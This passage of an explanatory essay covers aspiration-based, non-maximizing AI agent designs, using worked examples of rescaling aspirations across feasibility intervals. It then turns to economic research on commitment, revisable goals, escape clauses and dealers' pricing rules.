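The agent needs a world model, which lists the states it could be in, the actions open to it in each, and the probability of each result. Before acting, it works backwards from the end of the task to find the lowest and highest expected totals it could still get from each state. These two numbers are the ends of the state's feasibility interval. Every action has such an interval too. The agent then repeats five steps:

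1. Clip the current aspiration to each action's interval. An aspiration inside the interval stays as it is, and one outside moves to the nearest end.
2. Pick one action whose clipped aspiration is no higher than the current aspiration, and one whose clipped aspiration is no lower.
3. Choose between the two at random, with probabilities that make their clipped aspirations average out to the current aspiration.
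4. Take the chosen action and observe the new state.
5. Rescale the aspiration to the new state's interval.

For the last step, the agent measures how far up the action's interval its aspiration stood, and goes equally far up the interval of the state it has reached:

**λ = (aspiration − lowest for the action) / (highest − lowest for the action)**

**New aspiration = lowest for the new state + λ × (highest − lowest for the new state)**

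### Shopping for 2.5 apples

Suppose the agent is at home and its aspiration is 2.5 apples. It can walk to the market, take public transport or stay at home. Walking always gets it there before closing time, but public transport does so two-thirds of the time. At the market it can buy one pack of three apples or two packs.

From the market, the agent can get between 3 and 6 apples, so the interval for walking is also 3 to 6. For public transport it is 2 to 4, two thirds of each endpoint, and for staying at home it is 0. Clipping gives an aspiration of 3 for walking, 2.5 for public transport and 0 for staying at home.

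If the agent picks staying at home and walking as its two actions, it walks five times in six and buys one pack. If it picks public transport, it doesn't need to randomize between actions, because that action's aspiration is already 2.5. This is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the agent reaches the market, its aspiration becomes 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. If it misses the market, its aspiration becomes 0. Two thirds of 3.75 is 2.5, so the average is unchanged. At the market, the agent buys two packs a quarter of the time and one pack otherwise.

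| What the agent does | Chance of 0 apples | Chance of 3 | Chance of 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks five times in six, otherwise stays at home | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Takes public transport and rescales its aspiration | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2.5 |
| Takes public transport and keeps its aspiration at 2.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2 |

In the last row, the agent freezes its working aspiration, so it buys only one pack at the market and nothing makes up for the failed trips. To keep its promise of 2.5, it has to raise its aspiration after good luck and lower it after bad luck.

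The table also shows that the promise covers only the average. The first two plans both average 2.5, but the totals vary much more with public transport. A household that shops once and needs three apples does not benefit when the agent buys six to balance a failed trip that could have happened but didn't. The promise makes more sense for a task that the agent repeats every week, where surpluses and shortfalls can cancel out.

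### Why the average stays the same

According to the project's theorem, the expected total equals the starting aspiration exactly if the world model is correct and that aspiration lies within the first state's feasibility interval. The proof assumes that the task ends after finitely many steps and never returns to an earlier state. The proof works backwards from the end of the task, where nothing remains to collect.

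The random choice in step 3 preserves the average by construction. Rescaling preserves it because the ends of an action's interval are themselves averages. The lowest figure for public transport, 2, is the average of 3 on arrival and 0 otherwise, and the highest, 4, is the average of 6 and 0. If the agent goes the same fraction λ of the way up every state's interval, the results therefore average out to the point λ of the way up the action's interval:

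**Σ P(s′) × [gain on the way + lowest(s′) + λ × (highest(s′) − lowest(s′))] = lowest(a) + λ × (highest(a) − lowest(a))**

The right-hand side is the aspiration the agent had when it took the action. The equation depends on λ being the same in every state that might follow, including the unlucky ones.

An agent can miss its original aspiration on average if it uses the seemingly more natural method of subtracting whatever it has received from its aspiration. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* gives an example. An agent with an aspiration of 10 takes an action that yields 15 half the time and 1 half the time. After the 15, it would need to lose 5, which it cannot do. After the 1, it collects the remaining 9. Its total is 15 or 10, an average of 12.5. To average 10, it would have to stop at a total of 5 after receiving the 1.

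Freezing λ instead of the number also fails. In another example from the same report, an agent that always goes the fraction λ of the way from its worst action to its best averages 20λ². When λ is one half, it averages 5, a quarter of the maximum.

The theorem also allows a much cruder method, in which the agent tosses a weighted coin at the start and then either maximizes or minimizes the total throughout. An agent asked to restore the pre-industrial climate might then cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect, even though the expected temperature would be correct. The project clips aspirations to make such extremes less common, but an agent whose aspiration ends up at one end of an interval must still maximize or minimize from then on.

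### An aspiration of 60

The method also applies to the choice between a sure 50 and a gamble on 100, where a free signal shows whether the gamble's chance of paying is 0.9 or 0.1. After a good signal, the agent can average anything from 50 to 90, and after a bad one, anything from 10 to 50. Before the signal, it can therefore average anything from 30 to 70.

Suppose the agent's aspiration is 60, three quarters of the way up the available range. Rescaling gives an aspiration of 80 after a good signal and 40 after a bad one. These levels match the contingent threshold in the previous section, but they didn't have to be specified in advance, and they now refer to averages. The agent gambles three times in four after the good signal and one time in four after the bad one, so it averages 60 overall.

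This agent needs the signal, unlike the agents that would pay to avoid it. Without the signal, both options average 50, so the agent cannot reach an aspiration of 60. Free information can widen the feasibility interval but never narrow it. Good's theorem implies that the highest achievable average cannot fall, and the same argument applied to a minimizing agent implies that the lowest cannot rise. News that the model already includes can therefore never make a feasible aspiration infeasible.

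The agent still settles for 60 when it could have 70. If its owner would have liked more, this is the usual drawback of setting a threshold too low. A trader cannot push the agent's average below 60 as long as the model includes his offers. But because it aims for an exact amount of money, an agent with a sure 50 and an aspiration of 40 will give a trader 10 if that is the only way to get down to 40.

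### Ranges and goals that are out of reach

If the starting aspiration lies outside the feasibility interval, no policy can meet it. An agent asked for 8 apples can clip the aspiration to 6 and buy two packs, but it then behaves exactly like a maximizer. The bandit algorithms do much the same when no option meets their threshold. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* suggests replacing the two extreme policies with more moderate ones, so that the agent gets as close to its aspiration as these narrower bounds allow.

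The project also lets the aspiration be a range, such as an average of 2 to 3 apples. An exact value requires a finely balanced policy, while a range gives the agent more ways to succeed and more room to prefer safe actions. The agent gives each action a range no wider than its current one, so any mixture of two actions stays within bounds. After a successful trip by public transport, rescaling both ends turns 2 to 3 into 3 to 4.5. The midpoint is still 3.75, and the basic version of the algorithm mixes actions according to midpoints, so the agent again buys two packs a quarter of the time.

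### Several quantities at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to several quantities. A shopper might want ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most a euro each. The aspiration is a set of acceptable combinations of average totals, and the agent never merges the quantities into a single score. The set must be convex, meaning any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable.

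With one quantity, the achievable averages form an interval between the averages of the policies that minimize and maximize the total. With two quantities they form a polygon, which may have many corners. Dima and colleagues instead use a triangle whose corners are the averages that three reference policies achieve. With d quantities, they need d + 1 policies. When the agent moves to a new state, it maps each corner of the action's triangle to the corresponding corner of the state's triangle, and every point inside keeps its relative position. This preserves the average for the same reason as before. Every achievable aspiration has a set of reference policies that works.

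Dima and colleagues tested their search for those policies on randomly generated tasks with ten steps and about a million possible endings. With d quantities, the search needed fewer than 2d + 1 attempts on average for every d from one to eight, so fewer than 17 for eight quantities. These experiments measure how much computation the search needs, while the guarantee comes from the proof.

With several quantities, rescaling a whole set can produce averages outside it, so the new method shifts a copy of the set into place and shrinks it if it doesn't fit. In the apple example, this turns the range of 2 to 3 into 3.25 to 4.25 when the agent reaches the market. The agent then picks any action it likes and gives it as much probability as the range permits. If it prefers to buy one pack, it does so with probability 11/12 and otherwise buys two. It averages 3.25 at the market and about 2.2 overall,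 which is within the original range.

Sliding and shrinking can also impose an upper limit on a satisficer that was given only a minimum. Suppose an agent can only take public transport and must average at least 3 apples. The most it can average is 4, so its aspiration range is 3 to 4. At the market the range becomes 4.75 to 5.75, and the agent may no longer buy six apples every time, although six would satisfy the original request.

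The quantities can also be events, counted as 1 if they happen and 0 if not. An owner could ask for at least a 60% chance of reaching 80 and at most a 10% chance of ending with nothing. The earlier agents tried to maximize their chance of reaching their threshold. Asking for a fixed chance below 100% avoids this maximizing.

Heitzig's more recent work is closer to the maximizing that SatisfIA set out to avoid. The project's sequence of posts, *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*, runs to July 2024, and Dima and colleagues issued a slightly corrected version of their paper in February 2025. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes an AI system that favours actions which increase people's ability to achieve their goals, without always taking the highest-scoring action. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*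 (2026) develops a similar objective. The 2025 design still allows for promises, because the system's world model records which actions it has committed itself to and makes only those available.

### When the model is wrong

The agent's model includes the probability of missing the market, and the aspiration of 3.75 on arrival already allows for it. Now suppose public transport has become less reliable and arrives in time on only one trip in three. The agent still aims for 3.75 on arrival and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1.25, half of what it promised. The algorithm doesn't correct this, because the model treats both arriving in time and missing the market as possible on every trip.

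An unforeseen state causes a different failure. Suppose the agent reaches the market and finds only one pack left. It can't meet an aspiration of 3.75, so it buys the pack, and over many such trips it averages 2. If it had known about the shortage before leaving home, it could have walked five times in six and met its goal by averaging exactly 2.5.

Rescaling also ignores what the agent has actually received. Suppose it wants nine apples over two days and can buy three or six each day. It buys three on the first day, so its aspiration for the second is six. If the first pack happens to contain a fourth apple, rescaling still leaves the aspiration at six, and the agent ends with ten. An agent that subtracted what it had received would aim for five and end with nine on average. Subtraction can correct for such surprises, but it fails when chance makes the remaining aspiration infeasible. Rescaling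 handles chance correctly only if the model is right.

The internship experiments in *Aspiration-based Q-learning* show the same weakness. The agents had no world model and learned the value of each action by trial and error, using variants of Q-learning. A maximizer can choose well with inaccurate values as long as it ranks the best action first, but rescaling needs accurate values. In a simulated boat race and a repeated choice among slot machines, the estimates were still too low after 100,000 training steps, and rescaling missed its targets. After a million steps, it did as well as subtraction. On a third task, moving through an empty grid, the method performed poorly. The project was short and its results were preliminary. The team then switched to planning with a given model so that it could study the decision rule separately from learning problems.

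When the agent's model is imperfect, Dima and colleagues suggest that the agent could favour actions from which it expects to learn more. Better information would improve later plans, but it would not restore a guarantee that the agent had calculated from the wrong model, or determine what the aspiration should be when the model changes halfway through a task.

Suppose the agent reaches the market by public transport with an aspiration of 3.75 and finds that two packs now contain twelve apples, so the interval is 3 to 12. If it keeps the aspiration at 3.75, it still averages 2.5. If it keeps the same relative position, a quarter of the way up the interval, it aims for 5.25 and averages 3.5. Keeping the number is right here, but not if the agent learns that public transport arrives only once in three trips. It would then need 7.5 apples on each successful trip to average 2.5, more than an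 ordinary market visit allows.

Someone outside the algorithm can correct part of the error by setting a new aspiration for each task. In one of the project's examples, a household eats 21 apples a week and wants 5 in reserve, so each week it asks the agent for 26 minus the number left. If the agent's model is slightly wrong and it brings home only 90% of what it aims for, the reserve shrinks and the next request grows. The reserve settles at about 2.7 apples, and the household still gets its 21 a week. The household can do this without knowing what is wrong with the model, because it only needs to count the apples left.

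## What if the right revisions cannot be listed in advance?

A contingent threshold covers only news its author thought of and could describe. The homeowner can write down that she will lower her price if three similar houses sell for under $12,000. She is less likely to have a rule for what to do if the council announces a new road, or if her mother falls ill in another city. Some news can't go into a rule because nobody else can check it. For example, only she knows how badly she needs to move, and after two months of viewings she may exaggerate it.

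### A minimum, with freedom above it

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied this second difficulty in a model where a person divides a sum of money between spending now and saving for later. Before choosing, she learns how much she needs the money now, which nobody else can see. She knows in advance that temptation will make her give the future too little weight. If an outsider could verify her need, she could sign a contract that fixed her saving for each level of it. Since no one can, she can only remove some of her later options beforehand.

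She spends c and saves k, and her need is θ, which averages 1. Beforehand she wants to maximize θU(c) + W(k), where U and W are the utilities of spending and saving. When the time comes she maximizes θU(c) + βW(k), where β is below 1 and a lower β means a stronger temptation to spend.

Suppose she has 90, both utilities are logarithmic, β is 0.8, and θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. The best restriction is to make her save at least 40 and let her choose freely above that.

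| Need (θ) | Saving she would want beforehand | Saving if she chooses freely | Saving with a minimum of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| 1 | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| 1.25 | 40 | 35 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 31 | 40 |

The minimum binds whenever her need is above 1. Such needs average 1.25, and she would have wanted to save 40 at that level. At a need of 1.3, she spends as if her need were 1.3/0.8, or about 1.6, which is higher than any real need could be. The same is true of any need above 1.2. Her earlier self has no reason to allow this, so flexibility has no value in that range. Amador and colleagues show that the best minimum always binds at somewhat lower needs too.

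Judged by what she wanted beforehand, choosing freely is as bad as losing about 0.55 of her 90, compared with about 1 for fixing her saving at 45 and about 0.3 for setting the minimum. If β were 0.5, the best minimum would be 45 and she would save exactly that at every level of need, so freezing her saving there would be best. In this model, complete freezing is best only when temptation is strong compared with the range of real needs.

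The best restriction always includes a minimum, but a minimum alone is best only if F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ) never falls as θ rises towards the point where the minimum starts to bind. Here F is the cumulative distribution of needs, θ, and f is its density. A uniform distribution satisfies this condition. If high needs are much rarer than slightly lower ones, she may do better by also forbidding a range of middling amounts. Anyone who would have chosen an amount in that range must then move to one end of it, and the ban helps if enough people move towards saving more.

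Halac and Yared make a similar case for fiscal rules, because a constitution cannot spell out a policy for every shock to the economy. They extend the analysis to shocks that persist from one period to the next.

The equivalent for the homeowner is a minimum price, above which she is free to decide. This helps when she can predict which way she will err, for example if she tends to be impatient to sell. It does little to protect against a trader. In the threshold pump, the threshold moved between 40 and 80, so a minimum of 40 would have allowed every trade.

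### Paying to break the rule

Another approach is to let the agent make any revision, but with a penalty for doing so. Susanne Lohmann applied this idea to central banks in 1992. A government that promises low inflation is tempted to allow more later, so it appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Inflation is then lower on average, but the banker responds too little when the economy suffers a shock. In Lohmann's model, the government can dismiss the banker but suffers a penalty if it does. The banker knows the government would accept this penalty only after an extreme shock, and so gives way when one occurs.

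The same idea applies to the agent that chooses between a sure 50 and a gamble on 100 after a signal shows whether the chance of winning is 0.9 or 0.1. Suppose it must pay 15 whenever it changes its threshold. If the threshold starts at 40 and the signal shows 0.9, raising the threshold to 80 increases the agent's average payoff from 50 to 90, so it pays the 15 and averages 75. If the signal shows 0.1, it keeps the threshold at 40 and takes the 50. Across both signals it averages 62.5, compared with 50 if the threshold were frozen and 70 if revision were free. If the threshold starts at 80, the agent pays to lower it after the bad signal instead and also averages 62.5.

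An agent that revises only when it gains more than 15 on average will move its threshold from 40 to 80 when the gamble's chance of winning is above 0.65, and from 80 to 40 when the chance is below 0.35. It therefore ignores weaker signals. If the signal moved the chance only to 0.6 or 0.4, revising would gain at most 10, so the agent would keep its threshold and average 50 instead of the 55 it could get by revising.

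The agent also ignores a colleague's success in an unrelated venture. That news does not change the average payoff of either option, so revising gains nothing and the agent won't pay for it. Because the agent judges a revision by how much it is worth, nobody has to foresee such news or list it as irrelevant.

This works only if the agent compares the charge with its underlying utility, here the average payoff. Suppose it instead judges each revision by the new threshold. On hearing that a colleague has made 80, it would pay 15 to revise and 1 for the gamble, because a win would still leave it with 84. It would then have given up a sure 50 for a gamble worth 34 on average after both payments.

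Without temptation or false news, the charge only makes the agent worse off. But suppose excitement makes the gamble feel worth 50 more than it is. If revising is free, an agent that starts at 40 gambles after either signal and averages 50. With a charge of 15, the agent revises only after the good signal, because after the bad signal the gamble feels only 10 better than the sure payment. It then averages 62.5 after the charge.

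A charge of 11 would deter the same mistake and leave an average of 64.5. But if the excitement were worth 60, the agent would pay 15 after either signal and average 35, less than it would get with no charge. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, describe the opposite worry. The more strongly a government commits to an exchange rate, the more it loses by abandoning it, which discourages governments from making strong commitments.

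### Who makes the agent pay?

An agent that fines itself can also waive the fine, and if it can waive the 15 whenever it wants to revise, the fine deters nothing. In later work on institutions, Lohmann asked how a commitment can allow exceptions without opening "the back door to defections". Her answer in *Why Do Institutions Matter* is audience costs, the penalties that people watching impose on someone who breaks a commitment. The homeowner could tell her family that she will not sell below $15,000 without good reason. They need not list the good reasons beforehand, because they can judge her explanation when they hear it.

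An enforceable charge can still fail when other people respond to it. Obstfeld (1991) warned in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* that a clause letting governments change a fixed exchange rate at a political cost may work as intended, but can also lead to a much worse outcome than a rate that nobody can change.

The house sale shows how this can happen. Suppose the seller, who values the house at $12,000, pays $500 if she accepts less than $15,000, and every buyer would pay $15,000 if he had to. If buyers expect her to hold out, they offer $15,000, and she can safely refuse anyone who offers $13,000 because the next buyer will pay more. If they expect her to give way, they all offer $13,000. She accepts, because she gains $500 after the charge, whereas refusing would leave her with the house. Either expectation therefore turns out to be correct. With a charge above $1,000,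 she would refuse even if every buyer offered $13,000, so only the outcome that is better for her would remain. But she would also refuse $13,000 if the market really had fallen that far.

### Review dates, bands and outside judges

The agent could also limit when it revises. Suppose it reviews its threshold every 30 days, the signal arrives on a random day, and the choice is due ten days later. A review falls between the signal and the choice one time in three, so the agent averages about 56.7. A trader with gossip can sell it at most one swap per review, but he can save his most persuasive story for the day before a review.

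Random reviews would prevent this timing. Schaumburg and Tambalotti (2003) model something similar in *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy*. Their central bank makes the best plan it can, then abandons it with a constant probability that the public knows. The model ranges from a bank that always keeps its plan to one that never does, and it treats abandoning the plan as a weakness, not a precaution. If the agent reviewed its threshold with a chance of one in 30 each day, it would act on the signal 29% of the time and average about 55.8. It would learn slightly less than with fixed dates, but nobody could know which day to prepare for.

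The agent could also use a band, like the gap between the cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6. If it ignores estimates between 0.35 and 0.65, it makes the same choices as an agent that pays 15 but keeps the 15, so it can average 70 with the original signal.

The charge is still useful when the agent can't trust its own estimate or can't put its reasons into numbers. An agent that wants to gamble can persuade itself that a 0.6 chance is really 0.7, and so leave the band without paying. With the charge, it must want the gamble enough to pay 15. News about the agent's needs may also leave the estimate unchanged. For example, a band on the odds will not help a traveller whose train is cancelled, but she can decide that a revision is worth 15.

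Finally, the agent could let someone else set the threshold. An outsider who sees the signal and wants to maximize the agent's average payoff would set it at 80 or 40, depending on the signal.

| Who may revise, and when | Average if the signal shows 0.9 or 0.1 | Average if it shows 0.6 or 0.4 | What a trader must do to move the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 50 | Influence it before the freeze |
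| The agent, at any time | 70 | 55 | Supply any news the agent responds to |
| The agent, for a charge of 15 | 62.5 | 50 | Make a revision look worth more than 15 |
| The agent, outside a band of 0.35 to 0.65 | 70 | 50 | Move the estimate across the whole band |
| The agent, every 30 days | 56.7 | 51.7 | Supply news just before a review |
| An outsider who sees the signal | 70 | 55 | Mislead the outsider |

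The averages are for an honest signal and an agent that values payoffs correctly, so they measure only the payoff each arrangement loses by leaving information unused. The outsider does best here because he sees everything that matters. If some news is private, such as how badly the homeowner needs to move, he has to rely on what she tells him, and she can exaggerate to him as easily as to herself.

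### Self-sustaining goals

People often keep to a personal goal without a contract, a fine or a judge. *Goal Setting as a Self-Regulation Mechanism* (Suvorov and van de Ven, 2008) explains how loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, could make this possible.

Suppose a task takes 60 units of effort tomorrow and brings a reward of 100 units the day after. Today a woman wants to do it. Tomorrow she will count the next day's reward at only half its value, 50, which is less than the effort, so she will want to skip the task.

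Now suppose that she sets the goal of doing the task, and the goal becomes her reference point. She now feels gains and losses relative to the goal in addition to the payoffs themselves, with gains at full size and losses at twice their size. If she skips the task, she feels a gain of 60 from the effort saved, but she also feels the missing reward as a loss of 200, which counts as 100 because it comes a day later. Skipping therefore leaves her at −40. If she does the task, she feels no gain or loss relative to the goal, and the payoffs come to 50 − 60 = −10, so she does the task.

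Suvorov and van de Ven call such a goal self-sustaining, because once she has set it she prefers to carry it out. If c is the cost of the effort, v the reward, β the weight on later payoffs, η the weight on feelings of gain and loss, and λ the degree of loss aversion, the goal of doing the task is self-sustaining when:

**β ≥ (c / v) × (1 + η) / (1 + ηλ)**

With these numbers, β must be at least 0.4, compared with 0.6 without a goal. If β, her weight on later payoffs, were only 0.3, the goal would not hold, so she could not sensibly set it.

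The goal of skipping the task is self-sustaining too. If she expected to skip it, the unexpected effort would feel like a loss of 120 on top of its cost, and doing the task would leave her at −80. She would therefore keep either goal, and what she does tomorrow depends on which one she sets today.

Loss aversion can also make goals too rigid. Suppose the reward is 100, β is 0.9, and the task will take either 40 or 110 units of effort, with equal chances. She will learn which before she starts. Doing the task only when it is easy would gain 30 on average, compared with 25 for always doing it. But a flexible plan leaves her with a mixed reference point. When the task is hard and she skips it, she still feels the loss of a reward that she half expected. With these feelings included, always doing the task is worth 7.5 to her and doing it only when it is easy is worth −5. She therefore sets the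 rigid goal and keeps it, so she sometimes puts in 110 units of effort for a reward of 100.

Suvorov and van de Ven also compare one long-term goal with several short-term ones. In their model a person must complete two units of work over two periods. With short-term goals she does one unit in each period, however hard it is. With a long-term goal she can put off the first unit if it is hard, but doing both in the second period takes extra effort.

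Short-term goals are better when a high cost in the first period means a high cost in the second, because waiting gains nothing. The long-term goal can be better when a high cost now means a low one later. For example, if a unit costs 40 in the cheap period and 60 in the expensive one, and she is not loss-averse, waiting is worthwhile as long as doing both units in the cheap period adds less than 25% to the cost of the work. With the same loss aversion as before and each order of costs equally likely, the limit falls to about 8%. To choose how flexible her goal should be, she therefore needs to know whether high costs will last.

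Suvorov and van de Ven model how someone can keep a goal, but not when she should reconsider it. They assume that she cannot adjust the goal after setting it and that she correctly predicts her own behaviour. If she could lower the goal as soon as the work looked unpleasant, skipping the work would no longer feel like a loss.

### Students who could revise their goals

*Goal Setting, Information, and Goal Revision* (Van Lent, 2019) tested whether the chance to revise a goal weakens it. The experiment involved nearly 2,100 first-year and second-year students in economics courses at Erasmus University Rotterdam. Each course had two midterm exams, worth 10% of the grade each, and a final exam worth 80%. Van Lent randomly assigned whole tutorial groups either to a control group or to one of three treatments in which a survey asked students whether they wanted to set goals. After the first midterm,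 one treatment only reminded students of their goals, and the other two invited students to revise them. In one of these two, students had known from the start that they would be invited to revise, and in the other they had not.

About 70% of the survey respondents in the three groups set a grade goal. Their goals averaged about 7.9 on the Dutch ten-point scale, while the average grade among all the students before the experiment was 6.7. Students who knew they could revise their goals set slightly lower ones, but they were as likely as the others to set a goal and rated it as equally important.

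| Group | Second midterm, compared with the control group | Final grade, compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder only | −12% of a standard deviation | −6% |
| Surprise invitation to revise | −15% | −6% |
| Told from the start that they could revise | −4% | −3% |

Only the 15% drop is statistically significant at the 5% level. Goal-setting had no detectable effect on final grades in any group. The option to revise did not make students slack off before the first midterm, since those who knew about it scored no differently from the other goal-setters.

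A larger gap between a student's goal and first midterm grade was also associated with a lower score on the second midterm. For each grade point of difference, the score was 12% of a standard deviation lower in the group that was not invited to revise, and about 5% lower in the two groups that could revise. Van Lent suggests that students give up on goals that turn out to be unrealistic, but less so if they know they may change them.

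This is weaker evidence than the comparison between groups, because the students chose their own goals and those who missed by the most may differ in other ways. Van Lent also describes the smaller drop as applying to the students who knew from the start, but his calculation combines them with those who got the surprise invitation.

Only about 10% of the students with goals revised them when invited to, and those with the most unrealistic goals were no more likely to do so. Improved goals can therefore explain little of any benefit from the invitation. Students may have gained more from knowing they could change their goals than from changing them. The treatment was also mild, consisting of a few extra survey questions, and only 55% of the students filled in the first survey.

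An earlier experiment at the same university tested what happens when someone else suggests revising a goal. In *Goal setting and raising the bar*, van Lent and Souverijn (2020) studied 1,092 first-year students who met privately with mentors. Some mentors encouraged students to set a grade goal for a course, and others also challenged them to aim higher where that seemed appropriate. Students in the first group did significantly better than the control group, by 9% of a standard deviation according to van Lent, and the gain was larger for those who had been doing badly. The second group did not differ significantly from the control group. This doesn't prove that the challenge did harm, but it doesn't support the idea that an adviser improves a goal by raising it.

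These experiments measure motivation. Nobody in them was trying to profit from a change in a student's goal, so the results can't show how well a revisable goal would resist exploitation by a trader.

### Car dealers who wait before cutting

Used-car dealers face people who would profit from a lower threshold, and most of them use something like review dates. Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025), in *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, found that 97% of 628 dealers set prices by an aspiration level. According to an earlier version of the study, *Heuristic Pricing in an Uncertain Market*, they followed two types of car for 15 months on Europe's largest online used-car market, grouped cars that were identical in every advertised respect except price, and separately interviewed 55 dealers.

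The dealers, who hold a price for a set time and then cut it, need to observe only that the car is still unsold. They don't need a list of events that would justify a lower price, like the homeowner's list of market news.

Holding the price gives the dealer time to learn whether it is too high. If ten people look at a car each month and each has a 10% chance of buying it at a fair price, there is a 35% chance that it will still be unsold after one month. Failing to sell it in that time is therefore only weak evidence that the price is too high. After two months, the chance falls to 12%. A dealer with twice as many visitors would learn as much in half the time.

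Because the rule makes dealers wait before cutting prices, identical cars can end up with different prices. One of the researchers, shopping at the largest BMW used-car dealership in the world, found two virtually identical cars whose prices differed by more than 10%. If a dealer cuts prices by 4% every four weeks and two identical cars arrive twelve weeks apart, the first will have had three cuts by the time the second arrives and will cost nearly 12% less. Any buyer who looks at both will take the cheaper one, although the dealer has learned nothing that makes it worth less.

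Artinger and Gigerenzer argue that a simple rule can still beat a more sophisticated one when the data are poor. A complex pricing model has more quantities to estimate, and the estimates vary widely between samples when only a few comparable cars are on sale. A simple rule may be wrong on average but is less sensitive to this noise. They report "first evidence" that the dealers' rule of holding the price and cutting it on fixed dates can earn more than the pricing strategy in the standard economic model of such a market. This does not show that fixed dates are better than cutting the price as soon as there is good reason to.

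Artinger and Gigerenzer review surveys of other firms, which suggest that some change prices only on a schedule, while others also do so when their costs or markets change. The second kind can respond to an event that the schedule did not provide for, but someone has to decide at the time whether it justifies a new price.
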